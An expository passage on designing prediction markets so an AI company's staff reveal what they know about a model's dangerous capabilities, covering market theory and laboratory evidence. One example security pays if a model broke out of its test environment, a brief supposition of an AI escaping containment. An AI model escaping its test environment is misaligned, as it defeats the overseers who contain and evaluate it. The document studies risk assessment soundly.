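The tester moves each price to $1 or $0, and every price is $0 if the model is safe. The organiser can therefore recognise a dangerous model only if, for each of the six capabilities, at least one of its chosen contracts would pay. Finding the fewest contracts that meet this condition is a set cover problem, with capabilities as the items and contracts as the groups, and the answer here is A and B. Set cover is NP-hard, and any other set cover problem translates into a choice of contracts in the same way, so a fast method for finding the smallest informative set of contracts would also be a fast method for set cover.

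A natural shortcut is to start with the contract that covers the most capabilities, then keep adding the one that covers the most of what remains. Here the shortcut selects C first and still needs both A and B, so the organiser runs three contracts when two would do. The excess is small, and for set cover in general the shortcut never needs more than about 1 + ln *n* times the minimum, where *n* is the number of items to cover. It is less dependable with several partly informed traders. In the release example, neither contract is separable without the other, so a search that adds one contract at a time may make no progress after the first.

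The hardness result matters little for a market with a dozen candidate contracts. It concerns how the work grows in the worst cases as lists get longer, and a dozen contracts can form only 4,095 sets. A computer can check them all if the model has a manageable number of states. Fifty candidates can form more than a quadrillion sets, but an organiser willing to run at most three contracts would have only 20,875 to check. It could also accept a slightly larger set than necessary. Chen and colleagues conclude that designers will always have to accept some error, even if they could observe the signal structure perfectly, but that seems too pessimistic for markets of this size.

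Preparing the computer's input is harder. Before the computer can check even one set, somebody has to list every relevant state and record which employees can tell which states apart. A manager inside the company might be able to do this for a single test, but an outside regulator would mostly be guessing.

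## Design when the organiser does not know who knows what

Markets are more useful when the organiser doesn't know whom to ask. An organiser who knew that the evaluator had seen the score and the engineer had checked the test could ask them both. In an AI company, though, the organiser normally doesn't know who knows what. Companies typically restrict details of unreleased models and dangerous-capability tests to small teams, partly to prevent leaks, so few people have an overview. Any list of who knows what would soon be out of date, because staff change teams and rerun tests. Some evidence would never get onto the list, because the person who noticed something odd told nobody.

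The organiser's ignorance of who knows what matters because the same contract can work with one group of traders and fail with another. The danger contract fails when only the evaluator and the engineer trade it, but works if a colleague who knows both facts joins them. Chen and colleagues therefore ask which securities are informative under any signal structure, though they still assume that the traders know the structure.

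### Complete markets

They prove that a market is informative on every event under every signal structure if and only if it is complete. A market is complete if traders can use its securities to express any belief about the states. Formally, the securities and a constant payment must together include as many linearly independent payoffs (none a linear combination of the others) as there are states. The simplest complete market has one contract for each state, which pays $1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise, so its prices are the probabilities of the states.

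The score, soundness and danger contracts together make a complete market for the four states in the case of the evaluator and the engineer. If their prices in dollars are *h*, *s* and *d*, the probability of a high score on a sound test is (*h* + *s* + *d* − 1)/2, and similar formulas give the probabilities of the other three states.

Complete markets are distinguishing because different beliefs about the states always give different prices, so the organiser can work out the probability of any event from the prices. They are also separable because any two signals that the same trader might receive rule out different states, and so lead to different beliefs and valuations. If all the traders would agree on the prices whatever signals they received, each of them has only one possible signal left, and nobody has any information to add. In an incomplete market, two different beliefs can produce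 the same prices. If the traders' pooled information is compatible with both, the organiser can't tell which one they hold.

The main obstacle to a complete market is its size. Ten yes-or-no facts about a model and its tests make 1,024 states, so the market needs 1,023 contracts. Few people could put a sensible price on a state that combines all ten facts, such as "the score was high, the tools worked, the answers had not leaked" and so on. Software could let staff bet on simpler events and adjust the other prices automatically, but traders would still have to watch every price. Money is a smaller obstacle, because a logarithmic market over all 1,024 states, with *b* at 100 and equal opening prices, can lose at most 100 × ln 1,024, or $693.

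### The minimum for a single event

An organiser who cares about only one event might hope to need far fewer contracts. Let |*E*| be the number of states in which the event happens and |*Ē*| the number in which it doesn't. Chen and colleagues prove that a market that is informative on *E* under every signal structure has at least

min(|*E*|, |*Ē*|) − 1

linearly independent securities. If the model is dangerous in 300 of the 1,024 states and safe in the other 724, the organiser needs at least 299.

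To see why, suppose the organiser uses only 298 securities. A belief about which of the 300 dangerous states is true consists of 300 probabilities that sum to one, so 299 of them can vary freely. The 298 prices cannot fix 299 numbers, so two different beliefs give the same correct prices. Removing the probability that the two beliefs share leaves two non-overlapping groups of dangerous states, D1 and D2, each with its own odds. Every security has the same expected value in D1 as in D2. The same argument gives two groups of safe states, S1 and S2, whose correct prices also match each other.

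Now imagine two traders. One learns the row of this table and the other learns the column, and all four groups are equally likely:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | D1 (dangerous) | S1 (safe) |
| **Bottom row** | S2 (safe) | D2 (dangerous) |

Every row and every column contains one dangerous group and one safe group. Whatever the traders learn, they value each security halfway between its correct price under danger and its correct price under safety, so neither trader moves any price, as with the danger contract. If the two correct prices differ for even one security, the halfway price is wrong and the securities are not separable. If the two correct prices are the same for every security, the organiser cannot tell from them whether the model is dangerous, and the securities are not distinguishing.

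The formula gives only a minimum. For the evaluator and the engineer it gives one security, yet the danger contract fails by itself.

The theorem covers every possible signal structure, including ones as contrived as this table, but knowing even a little about the structure helps a great deal. Suppose the organiser knows that each of the ten facts is known to at least one trader, but not to whom. Then ten contracts, one for each fact, are informative on every event. Somebody knows the exact value of each contract and would correct any other price, so the ten final prices identify the state. However, the assumption that somebody knows each fact may be false. A tool may have broken without anyone noticing, or two people may each hold half of a clue.

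### Traders who can look for more evidence

So far the traders have had a fixed stock of evidence, but in practice an employee who sees a chance of profit can rerun a test or read more transcripts. The April 2026 draft of *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* extends Ostrovsky's model by letting a trader buy a further signal before each trade. A more informative signal costs at least as much as a less informative one. Traders now get stuck at a wrong price only if they all agree on it and none of them expects to gain by buying another signal.

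The draft assumes that the traders' pooled information identifies the true state. It then classifies securities by their payoffs alone, without reference to who is trading. With four or more states, every security whose payoff varies belongs to one of three classes:

| What the security pays | Does its price absorb the pooled information under every signal structure? |
|---|---|
| One amount in a single state and another amount everywhere else; or its lowest amount in one state, its highest in another and the same middle amount everywhere else | Yes, even if traders can't buy evidence |
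| A different amount in every state | Yes, once evidence is cheap enough |
| The same amount in two states, and amounts in two other states that are both higher or both lower | Not always, however cheap evidence becomes |

An ordinary event contract belongs in the bottom row if the event happens in at least two states and does not happen in at least two others. The danger contract meets this condition, as does a contract on an event that happens in 300 of 1,024 states.

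These contracts can fail even when evidence is cheap, because traders who are almost certain have little reason to buy it. Suppose the evaluator and the engineer start with a probability of 0.0005 for each dangerous state and 0.4995 for each safe one. Both then value the danger contract at a tenth of a cent, whatever they have seen. With *b* at 100, a perfect check of whether the model is dangerous would earn either of them 79 cents on average, compared with $69.31 if the price were 50 cents. If the check costs a dollar, nobody will pay for it, and the price stays at a tenth of a cent even when the two employees' combined knowledge proves that the model is dangerous. If the check costs less, the same thing happens when the starting price is closer to zero. The average error is tiny because the model is dangerous in only one such case in a thousand, but the organiser set up the market to catch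 that case.

Almost any contract that an organiser could settle belongs in the bottom row. Once each state also specifies who has seen what, a contract on a test score pays the same whether or not a colleague has read the results. A security outside that row would have to pay different amounts depending on what the traders knew. The draft treats the bottom row as a small exception because a security with payoffs picked at random would almost never pay the same amount in two states, but the payoffs of real contracts are not picked at random.

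When easily obtained evidence helps, its effect is sudden. The draft's main example applies to a security that pays $1 for each of three tests the model passed, where a pass and a fail were equally likely on each test. One trader knows only whether the number of passes is odd or even. The other knows only whether all three results were the same. Both traders value the security at $1.50 whatever they have learned, so at first the price doesn't move.

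If the cost of evidence falls far enough, the second trader starts to buy it, but only when all three results were the same, because the security is then worth $0 or $3 and there is more to gain than when it is worth $1 or $2. The first trader can tell from whether the price moves if the results were the same, and combines this with knowing whether the number is odd or even to get the exact number. A slight fall in cost at that point therefore takes the market from revealing nothing to revealing the exact number. An organiser could achieve the same by raising *b*, since doubling the rewards has the same effect on traders as halving their costs.

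*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* compares the market with a poll in which each trader buys as much evidence as seems worthwhile, everyone announces one estimate at the same time, and the organiser averages the estimates. As evidence gets cheaper, the poll improves only gradually. If no affordable signal can rule out a state for certain, the market beats the poll under every uncertain prior exactly when the traders cannot get stuck. The poll is a weak benchmark, though, because it allows no discussion and no second round.

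### Traders who dislike vague odds

There is no long record of AI models helping to make biological weapons from which to estimate a probability, so an employee might honestly be able to say only that the chance is between 0% and 30%. Galanis and colleagues model such traders as holding a range of probabilities and judging every trade by the least favourable one. They cite a survey in which about 65% of investors were averse to this kind of ambiguity. Under a market scoring rule, these traders leave the current price alone if it matches any probability in their range, because every move away from it is an expected loss under at least one of those probabilities.

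The paper's example is a contract that pays $1 if Britain votes for Brexit. The three possible states are Brexit, no Brexit and a cancelled referendum. The first trader knows only whether the referendum was cancelled, and the second knows only whether the result was no Brexit. Because the contract pays in only one state, it is separable, so traders with a precise prior would price it correctly.

Suppose instead that both traders initially put the probability of Brexit anywhere from 0 to 1/3, and the price opens at zero. The first trader learns that the referendum went ahead, which changes their range to between 0 and 1/2. Zero is still in the range, so they leave the price there. They would have done the same if the referendum had been cancelled, so the second trader learns nothing and also leaves the price at zero. It stays there even if Brexit has won and the traders could establish this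 by combining what they know.

The range can be arbitrarily narrow, as long as it includes zero. A positive opening price would solve the problem in this example, because the first trader would sell the contract down to zero only after a cancellation. But Galanis and colleagues also construct cases in which several opening prices fail, so whoever sets the opening price can influence how much the market reveals.

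They also mention a real market on the referendum, which gave leaving a 15% chance at its close while the polls were nearly even. That is weak evidence for the theory, since a 15% chance comes up about one time in seven.

As a remedy, Galanis and colleagues propose a stricter condition, strong separability. For any price and any set of states in which that price is wrong, at least one trader must be certain, in at least one of those states, whether the price is too high or too low. Ordinary separability requires only that some trader's average estimate differ from the price. They prove that strongly separable securities are exactly those whose prices always come to reflect the pooled information of traders who dislike ambiguity, and the results of their laboratory experiment are consistent with this.

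A contract that pays $1 if the referendum goes ahead is strongly separable, because the first trader always knows its value, but the organiser can't learn from its price whether Brexit won. If the organiser knows the signal structure, Galanis and colleagues show how to build a strongly separable security that pays a different amount in every state. For the evaluator and the engineer, it could pay $1 for a high score on a sound test, $1.50 for a high score on a misleading test, $2 for a low score on a sound test, and $2.50 for a low score on a misleading test. The evaluator always knows whether the value is below or above $1.75, and the engineer can then work out the exact value. But the model is dangerous at $1 and $2.50 and safe at $1.50 and $2, so this security is as awkward to trade as the coded one.

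An organiser who doesn't know the signal structure has no such recipe. With three or more states, no security with a varying payoff is strongly separable under every signal structure. Even the contract that pays in a single state, which is always separable, can fail to be strongly separable. Galanis and colleagues add that a market with a good record may stop working when its traders change, which is a concern in companies with high staff turnover. The ten contracts on single facts still work, as long as somebody knows each fact. That person is certain of the contract's value and will correct a wrong price, however vague their other beliefs.

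### Partial revelation

All of these results concern whether a market reveals everything its traders know, but that standard may be too demanding. A board deciding whether to delay a release, for example, may only need to know whether the risk is closer to 5% or 50%.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example in which a price can be useful even though it leaves out some of what people know. Two people share information that makes an event either 10% or 90% likely. Each also has a private clue that is useless alone, but the two clues together would settle whether the event happens. Their estimates agree at 10% or 90% from the start and never reveal the clues. An organiser who acted on that price would still be right nine times in ten.

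The danger contract, by contrast, can stay at 50 cents and reveal nothing. The two cases differ in how much the traders' evidence overlaps. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, as with two tests of the same ability, and complements if each is worth more, as with the score and the check on the test.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives a reassuring theorem for substitutes. It applies when traders' signals are independent given the outcome. Two hacking tests meet this condition if, among dangerous models and also among safe ones, knowing the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other. If the trading so far has left each of *n* traders with at most ε of unrevealed information about the event, then together they have at most *n*ε.

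Under the logarithmic rule, this information is proportional to the profit a trader could expect from revealing it. If none of 20 traders could expect to make more than 50 cents from what they still know, everything they have left to reveal is worth at most $10. By comparison, certainty about an event with even odds is worth $69.31 when *b* is 100. The organiser doesn't need to know who holds which evidence, and the bound holds even if prices are noisy and traders reveal only a summary of what they believe. The bound doesn't apply to complements. In the danger contract's stalemate, each trader's knowledge is worth nothing alone, but the two pieces together are worth the full $69.31.

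Signals at an AI company will seldom be exactly independent given the outcome. If one faulty setup affects several tests, for example, their errors will be correlated. Frongillo and colleagues use a different condition, which even two identical signals satisfy. Learning one person's signal must improve the estimate less if you already know the other's, however much the two have already disclosed. When this holds, two people who nearly agree are both close to the estimate they would reach by sharing all their information. If the condition fails slightly, this guarantee weakens only slightly.

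The guarantee is very loose, however. To ensure a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points, the two people would have to agree to within about 0.006 percentage points. The result shows that overlapping evidence protects against a badly wrong consensus, but it is too weak for an organiser to judge from it how far to trust a particular price.

An ordinary contract on danger should therefore combine the results of several test teams fairly well, but it may do badly at combining those results with somebody's knowledge that the tests were flawed. The organiser can't tell from the price whether the contract has failed to combine what traders know, because the price could be 50 cents either when nobody knows the answer or when two people each know half of it.

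Besides adding contracts on the tests themselves, the organiser could let traders explain their trades. Chen and colleagues suggest studying the comments people post with their trades. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a modified prediction market in which experts publish their evidence directly, so that the market has only public information to process. If an engineer writes "the test tool was broken", colleagues don't have to infer it from a price. But written comments are easier to trace than trades and may contain dangerous details.

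Even where traders' evidence overlaps, the organiser can take reassurance from a quiet market only if the traders have little left to gain from what they know. Frongillo and colleagues caution that a trader may instead be withholding evidence until revealing it is more profitable.

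## When informed traders wait and when others refuse to trade with them

A board deciding whether to release a model needs the price to be accurate before it decides. Ostrovsky's theorem guarantees only that the price of a separable security will eventually reflect what the traders know. Whether this happens in time depends on whether traders gain by trading early, which depends on how their pieces of evidence are related.

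### Substitutes and complements

In *Informational Substitutes*, Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner make the distinction between substitutes and complements precise. Let V(A) be the expected score of someone who sees signal A and reports an honest probability, and V(∅) the expected score of someone who knows only the prior. Signals A and B are substitutes if

V(A, B) − V(A) ≤ V(B) − V(∅),

and complements if the inequality runs the other way. Under a market scoring rule, these differences are also what traders expect to earn. Here are three cases under the logarithmic rule with *b* at 100:

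| What the two traders know | First to trade expects | Second to trade expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw the same test | $19.27 | $0 |
| Each saw a separate test | $19.27 | $12.65 |
| One saw the score, the other checked the test | $6.94 | $61.09 |

In the first two rows, the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each test is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The third row is the danger contract, but a high score and a sound test now each have a probability of 0.7, so the price opens at 58 cents. The first trader can move the price only to 70 or 30 cents, and the second moves it to $1 or $0.

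Suppose the evaluator can trade both before and after the engineer, who trades once. Each does best to reveal everything on their last turn, so the final price reflects both signals. Their expected gains then add up to a fixed total, here $68.03, and the evaluator earns most by leaving the engineer as little as possible. Revealing the score at once would leave the engineer $61.09, while waiting leaves only $6.94, so the evaluator waits. If the two people instead hold results from separate tests, revealing at once leaves the other person $12.65, while waiting leaves $19.27, so it is better to reveal at once. If both saw the same test, whoever reveals the result second earns nothing.

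Chen and Waggoner's general theorems need a stronger definition of substitutes, because a trader can reveal only part of a signal. B must add less value once someone has learned any part of A, even a deliberately blurred version of it. If signals are strict substitutes in this sense, traders rush to reveal what they know in every equilibrium. If signals are strict complements, traders hold back as long as they can.

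These theorems assume that traders can always work out one another's signals from honest prices. The third row violates this assumption, since two different pairs of findings make danger certain. Kong and Schoenebeck cover this case by letting traders hide information but not mislead. They find that waiting until the end is an equilibrium when the signals are independent of each other, as the score and the test's soundness are here. Revealing at once is an equilibrium when the signals are independent given the outcome. They also showed that traders can't settle on a badly wrong price under this second condition, so the same kind of evidence protects an organiser against both false consensus and delay.

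Five people at an AI company who have read the same test transcripts should move the price soon after the market opens, because each knows that the others could trade first. An engineer who has noticed that a test was misconfigured has reason to wait until the price reflects the scores. Many people will have both kinds of information. For example, a transcript may show how well the model did and also hint that a tool was broken. Its reader might trade on the result immediately but wait to trade on the hint.

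An organiser that expects traders to delay should close the market before it has to decide, but even that may not be enough. In the theory, each trader has a separate last turn. If all staff can trade until noon on Thursday, two people who both wait until then may trade too late to learn from each other.

### Changing the scoring rule

Whether signals are substitutes depends on the scoring rule as well as the evidence, so an organiser might look for a rule that rewards early trading. *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes* (Anunrojwong, 2018) proves that no such rule exists for the danger contract, because its payoff follows an exclusive-or pattern, in which changing either fact always reverses the answer. Two facts that combine this way are complements for every decision problem, and therefore under every scoring rule. The result still holds with some uncertainty, for example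 if a high score on a sound test or a low score on a misleading one makes danger only 90% likely, and the other two combinations make it 10% likely.

When two yes-or-no facts settle the outcome and every combination of them is possible, exclusive-or is the only pattern with this property, so other contracts are more promising. For the contract that pays only after a high score on a sound test, with all four states equally likely, the first trader expects to earn $21.58 under the logarithmic rule and the second $34.66. Suppose the organiser instead asks traders to call the model dangerous or safe, with a penalty of $3 for missing a danger and $1 for a false alarm. The first trader then expects to earn 50 cents for improving the call and the second 25 cents, so going first is worth more than going second. This rule is crude because traders don't report a probability, and an evaluator who trades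 twice could still gain by revealing the score only partly at first.

Anunrojwong shows how to search for a suitable rule by linear programming if the organiser knows the signal structure. Guessing is risky because two independent noisy measurements of the same number, which look like substitutes, are complements under many standard rules when people forecast the number itself rather than a yes-or-no event.

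To keep traders from waiting on the danger contract, the organiser has to change what people trade. If it offers only a contract on the score, the evaluator earns the same whether or not the engineer has traded, so a small penalty for lateness, or a colleague who has seen the same score, is enough to get the evaluator to trade early. If the danger contract trades alongside it, the evaluator may again hold back the score in order to trade last on danger. Adding a score contract to the danger contract can therefore end a stalemate without getting the evaluator to trade early.

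### Bluffing

A trader who expects another turn can withhold information, or can mislead other traders and then profit by correcting their mistakes. *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets* (Dimitrov and Sami, 2008) analysed the misleading strategy.

The contract that pays only after a high score on a sound test opens at 25 cents and is vulnerable to bluffing. An evaluator who has seen a low score knows the contract is worthless and can sell it down to zero for a certain gain of $28.77. The evaluator can instead buy until the price reaches 50 cents, as if the score had been high, and lose $40.55 on that trade. Half the time, the engineer has found a sound test, believes the evaluator and pushes the price towards $1. If the engineer stops at 99 cents, the evaluator can then sell down to zero and gain $460.52. The bluff earns $189.71 on average, compared with $28.77 for selling immediately,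 so the engineer has good reason not to trust the first trade completely.

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) solves a version in which two coins replace the score and the test, and the first trader can only tell the truth or pretend to have seen heads. With fair coins, the paper's formula implies that an evaluator with a low score bluffs one time in three. An engineer with a sound test allows for this and stops at 75 cents, which makes honesty and bluffing equally profitable for the evaluator.

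The evaluator corrects the price on the last turn, so the final price is right. But a board that checked the price just after the engineer's trade would see 75 cents, when honest trading would have left it nearly certain. A board that checked even earlier would see 50 cents when the true chance, allowing for bluffs, was 37.5%. Because this contract is separable, its price is guaranteed to aggregate traders' information eventually, but that guarantee doesn't prevent misleading prices along the way. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues show that if trading has no last turn and traders' signals are independent, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades.

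Their remedy is to shrink the gains and losses on later trades. The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* describes this as charging people to trade late. In the example, halving the gains and losses on the evaluator's final trade reduces bluffing from one time in three to one in fifteen, and the engineer moves the price to about 94 cents. With this discounting, the price approaches its fully informed value at an exponential rate in every equilibrium, though more slowly when the signals are stronger complements. But someone who first notices a broken tool in the sixth week earns little for revealing it. An organiser could reduce this problem by opening a new market whenever a new round of tests begins.

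### Why others refuse to trade

In all these examples, an automated market maker takes the other side of every trade. In an ordinary market, a person has to be willing to take the other side, and that person has good reason to be wary of insiders.

Suppose an outsider offers to sell a contract that pays $1 if an event with a 50% chance of happening occurs. Some potential buyers want the contract for their own reasons, whatever the odds. The rest are insiders, who know whether the event will happen and buy only if it will. If half the potential buyers are insiders, the event happens in two-thirds of the cases in which somebody buys, so the outsider must charge 67 cents to break even. If nine in ten are insiders, the break-even price is 91 cents. If all of them are, it is $1, and no insider can profit by buying. This is an example of adverse selection, in which the people most eager to trade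 at a price are those who know it is wrong.

The no-trade theorems are the extreme case of this reasoning. As Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues summarise the result, risk-neutral traders who share a prior don't trade at all in a market without a subsidy, however much their information differs. One trader's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both be right to expect a profit, and an offer to sell is itself a reason not to buy.

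People with different priors might still trade, since each can think the other is mistaken. Galanis examines when even they would not trade. In his model, a "common knowledge trade" requires that the traders value a security differently and that their valuations are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Whether such a trade can happen depends on a property called threshold verifiability. The property concerns every state that some trader thinks possible, or thinks another trader might think possible, and so on. A security is threshold verifiable if its value is the same in all those states, or if, for some amount *x*, some trader might have received either a signal showing that the value is below *x* or a different signal showing that it is above *x*. In the second case, the trader's valuation would differ between the two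 signals whatever their prior, so it can't already be common knowledge. Threshold verifiability therefore rules out common knowledge trade. Galanis proves the converse for securities that pay a different amount in every state.

Neither the evaluator nor the engineer can ever tell alone whether the danger contract is worth more or less than 50 cents. If their priors differ, they can keep disagreeing openly and trading. A manager who has read both their reports knows whether the contract is worth $1 or nothing. If that manager joins the market, the contract becomes threshold verifiable, and a colleague who receives an offer has to wonder whether it comes from the manager. In an automated market, the manager would correct the price.

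The theorem describes an extreme case, because traders on an anonymous exchange seldom know one another's valuations and some enjoy gambling. Galanis gives a real example of insiders driving others away from 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse. Dealers in bond futures made large profits from privileged knowledge of customers' orders, and trading became very thin. But Russia had just defaulted on its debt, which could have frightened traders away even without the insiders.

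His example of catastrophe bonds is more useful to a designer. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, but they are willing to buy them because no scientist can be certain that a hurricane is coming. By the same logic, outsiders should be more willing to trade a contract on a model that a company has yet to train than one on a test its staff have already run, which is unfortunate because insiders know most about the finished test.

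### Agreement that lasts

Threshold verifiability can disappear as traders learn from each other. Suppose a security pays $5 if the model broke out of its test environment. If there was no breakout, it pays $1 if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. The evaluator would know about a breakout, so the security is threshold verifiable at first. But once the evaluator names a value below $5, the engineer can rule out a breakout. That leaves only the danger contract, which two people with different priors may disagree about forever.

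Galanis proves that the price reaches the security's true value if the security is threshold verifiable once traders can learn nothing more from each other's trades. This holds even for non-separable securities and traders with different priors, but it assumes that everyone trades honestly at every turn. An organiser can hardly check the condition in advance, because it depends on what traders still won't know when they stop learning from the trades.

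### Paying for someone to trade with

When traders refuse to trade with better-informed ones, the usual remedy is a market maker that always trades and expects to lose money. Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, explain why someone would accept that loss. Their example is a farmer who must decide how much to plant before knowing how much it will rain. Local weather experts can find out more, at a cost, but nobody wants to bet against them. A commercial market maker, which has to break even, would refuse to operate, and the experts would then have no reason to gather information.

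The farmer can afford to run the market at a loss because a better forecast leads to better planting. She lets the price respond too little to the experts' orders so that they can profit from what they know. She accepts trading losses until another dollar lost would improve her planting by less than a dollar. This subsidy is largest when she is most uncertain about the rain.

So the organiser pays for a better decision. On a public exchange, people who trade for fun or for other unrelated reasons can pay instead, through their losses to insiders. A market among a dozen colleagues is unlikely to have many such traders.

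The farmer still buys too little information. Tetlock and Hahn calculate that, as the number of experts grows, the amount she gets them to gather approaches about 79% of what would be best for society, because she has to cover their profits as well as their costs. They add that she may buy even less if some of the benefit goes to her customers. An AI company is in a similar position if much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders, which is an argument for a regulator or an independent funder to share the cost.

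Tetlock and Hahn's experts trade only once, so they cannot wait. Where traders can wait, a larger subsidy doesn't make them trade sooner, because raising *b* increases the rewards for trading first and trading last in the same proportion.

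## Evidence from laboratory experiments and company markets

Laboratory experiments test the theory more directly than company markets do, because researchers hand out the private signals and so know what the price would be if the traders pooled all their information. Nobody inside a company knows that price, so the usual check is whether the market forecast better than the firm's own planners. The laboratory results are less encouraging than the theorems.

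### One security or one for each state

*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988) reports the experiment that most later work copies. In each trading period, one of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. If it was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out by talking. Instead, they traded securities by calling out bids and offers, and kept their profits. Plott and Sunder ran eleven markets of eight or twelve traders each, with students in Chicago, at Caltech and at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad.

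Some markets had a single security that paid a different amount in each state. Others had a separate security for each state, which makes a complete market. Plott and Sunder also varied whether a security paid every trader the same amount in a given state. In some markets, it might pay one trader 70 francs (the experiment's currency) and another 230.

When a single security paid different traders different amounts, its price failed to reflect their combined information. In one such market, the price stayed about the same whatever the state. Prices came close to their fully informed values when there was a security for each state, or when a single security paid everyone the same. One Caltech group traded a security worth 50, 240 or 490 francs, depending on the state. The last time each value came up, the average price was 50, 240 and 489 francs respectively.

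For the price to reach the security's true value, traders have to learn from the bids that others don't make. Suppose the security is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490, and its true value is 50. Traders who know that it isn't 240 value it at 270, and traders who know that it isn't 490 value it at 145. Anyone who knew that it wasn't 50 would pay up to 365. Since nobody bids above 270, everyone can infer that no trader has ruled out 50, which is possible only if the value is 50.

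Plott and Sunder suspected that traders need to work out why others are trading. When payoffs differ between traders, a high bid may come from someone with good news or from someone who earns more from the security. An event contract avoids this problem in principle because it pays everyone the same amount, but an employee whose shares would fall if a model proved dangerous still has a different stake in the outcome from a colleague without shares.

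### The replication

The successes came from only five markets. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) repeated each of those markets four times, with 144 undergraduates at Chapman University in California. They registered the plan in advance and followed the original procedure, including running the auctions by hand.

The success largely disappeared in the replication, which Corgnet and colleagues reported in a 2019 draft. In one period of a market with a security for each state, the X security should have traded at 230 francs and the Y security at nothing. The average prices were 215 and 1 in the original experiment but 98 and 67 in the replication. Across all 20 sessions, prices were further from the fully informed values than from the predictions of a model in which traders use only their own clue and learn nothing from prices.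 Full information did better than that model on one measure, the share of price changes that did not move away from the predicted value. So the students may have learned something from each other, but not enough to bring prices close to the fully informed values. Sessions with experienced traders went no better.

Corgnet and colleagues calculate that someone who initially gave a 50% chance that such markets reflect pooled information better than the no-learning model should have raised it to 95% after the original experiment and lowered it to 0.2% after the replication. The 0.2% figure assumes that any real effect is as large as the one Plott and Sunder found, so a weaker effect could still exist.

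The same researchers then tried the one combination Plott and Sunder had left out, in which each state has its own security and each security pays every trader the same. In all eight sessions, each with 12 new students, average prices were closer to the fully informed values than to the predictions of either rival model.

| | One security | A security for each state |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs differ between traders** | Failed in the original | Worked in the original, failed in the replication |
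| **Same payoffs for everyone** | Worked in the original, failed in the replication | Worked when Corgnet and colleagues tried it |

The failure in the bottom left of the table matters most for the theory, because that security is separable. Take the version that pays 50, 240 or 490, and suppose all traders agree on its value whatever clues they might have received. If 50 is possible, there could be a trader who has ruled out 490 but not 50. That trader would value the security below 240, so the agreed price must be below 240. But if the true value were 240 or 490, half the traders would have ruled out 50 and would value the security at 240 or more. The value must therefore be 50, and the agreed price is right. Similar reasoning applies if 50 is impossible.

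The Chapman students did not reach the correct price for this security, although ideal traders could not have settled on any other. The experiment was not a strict test of Ostrovsky's theorem, because the students traded with each other for seven minutes at a time, without an automated market maker. But the result suggests that an organiser should treat separability as a minimum requirement.

The combination that worked resembles most real prediction markets, as Corgnet and colleagues point out, but it was a complete market over only three states. The danger contract alone does not make a complete market, so the experiment supports offering it with the score and soundness contracts more than it supports offering it alone.

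Even the successful markets had pricing errors that would matter to a board. In the twelfth period of one design, the security for the true state averaged 510 francs, close to its payoff of 525. Another security, which would have paid 125 francs in a different state but was worthless in the true one, still averaged 63. That price implies a 50% probability for a state that the traders' combined information ruled out. In the second design, the comparable price had fallen to 1 franc by the last period. Corgnet and colleagues advise caution until someone else replicates their result, which seems right because the 1988 result looked just as solid.

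### How much private information reaches the price

Success or failure is a crude measure, because an organiser might be content with a price that reflects most of what staff know. *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) estimates the share of information that prices reflect, using a large number of experimental markets. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. Corgnet and colleagues note that in an earlier version of that study, even the traders' combined signals did not reveal the security's value with certainty. Staff's combined knowledge will usually leave similar uncertainty about dangerous capabilities, so this estimate may be a better guide than experiments in which two clues are enough for certainty. If it holds at an AI company, the price will be too close to what outsiders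 already believe.

Publishing more information may make market prices less informative. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) found that traders in a laboratory market bought less information of their own after a public signal was released. Prices also became less informative, mainly because traders gave the public signal too much weight. By analogy, if a company publishes a test result while a market is open, staff might trade on that result and stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

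A steady price does not show that a market has aggregated what its traders know. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) reports markets in which prices had no correlation with the securities' true values but were not especially volatile. Traders had settled into their own price norms. If a contract on a dangerous capability trades at 10 cents for a month, the price could reflect careful checking or just habit.

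### Vague odds and separate markets

These experiments gave traders exact probabilities, which AI company staff won't have. Galanis and colleagues compared markets in which students had precise odds with markets in which the odds were vague. They tested both ordinary separable securities and strongly separable ones, which should work even when the odds are vague. Vague odds made prices reflect the traders' combined information significantly less well for ordinary separable securities, but made no significant difference for strongly separable ones.

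The experimenters also varied the opening price, which influenced what students did when the odds were vague and the security was only separable, but not when the security was strongly separable. An organiser could check for this effect by opening two otherwise identical markets at different prices and seeing whether they converge, although this would split an already small group of traders.

Markets can sometimes combine traders' information even when the traders are split up, which matters if two teams at an AI company are not allowed to see each other's market. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, tested such an arrangement with 216 students in Shanghai. Four traders in one market knew that one state was false, and four in another market knew that a second state was false. Neither group could see the other's prices. The only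 link was two or six intermediaries, who had no clues but could trade in both markets. Each market had a security for each state, which paid everyone the same 20 points. Most groups played 12 rounds after five rounds of training.

Prices in both markets converged towards the fully informed values as traders gained experience, though this took more experience with two intermediaries than with six. In the market with two, the intermediaries earned more than the informed traders, who seem to have relied more on signals other than completed trades, such as bids that nobody accepted. Competition among six intermediaries brought their profits down to about the same level as everyone else's.

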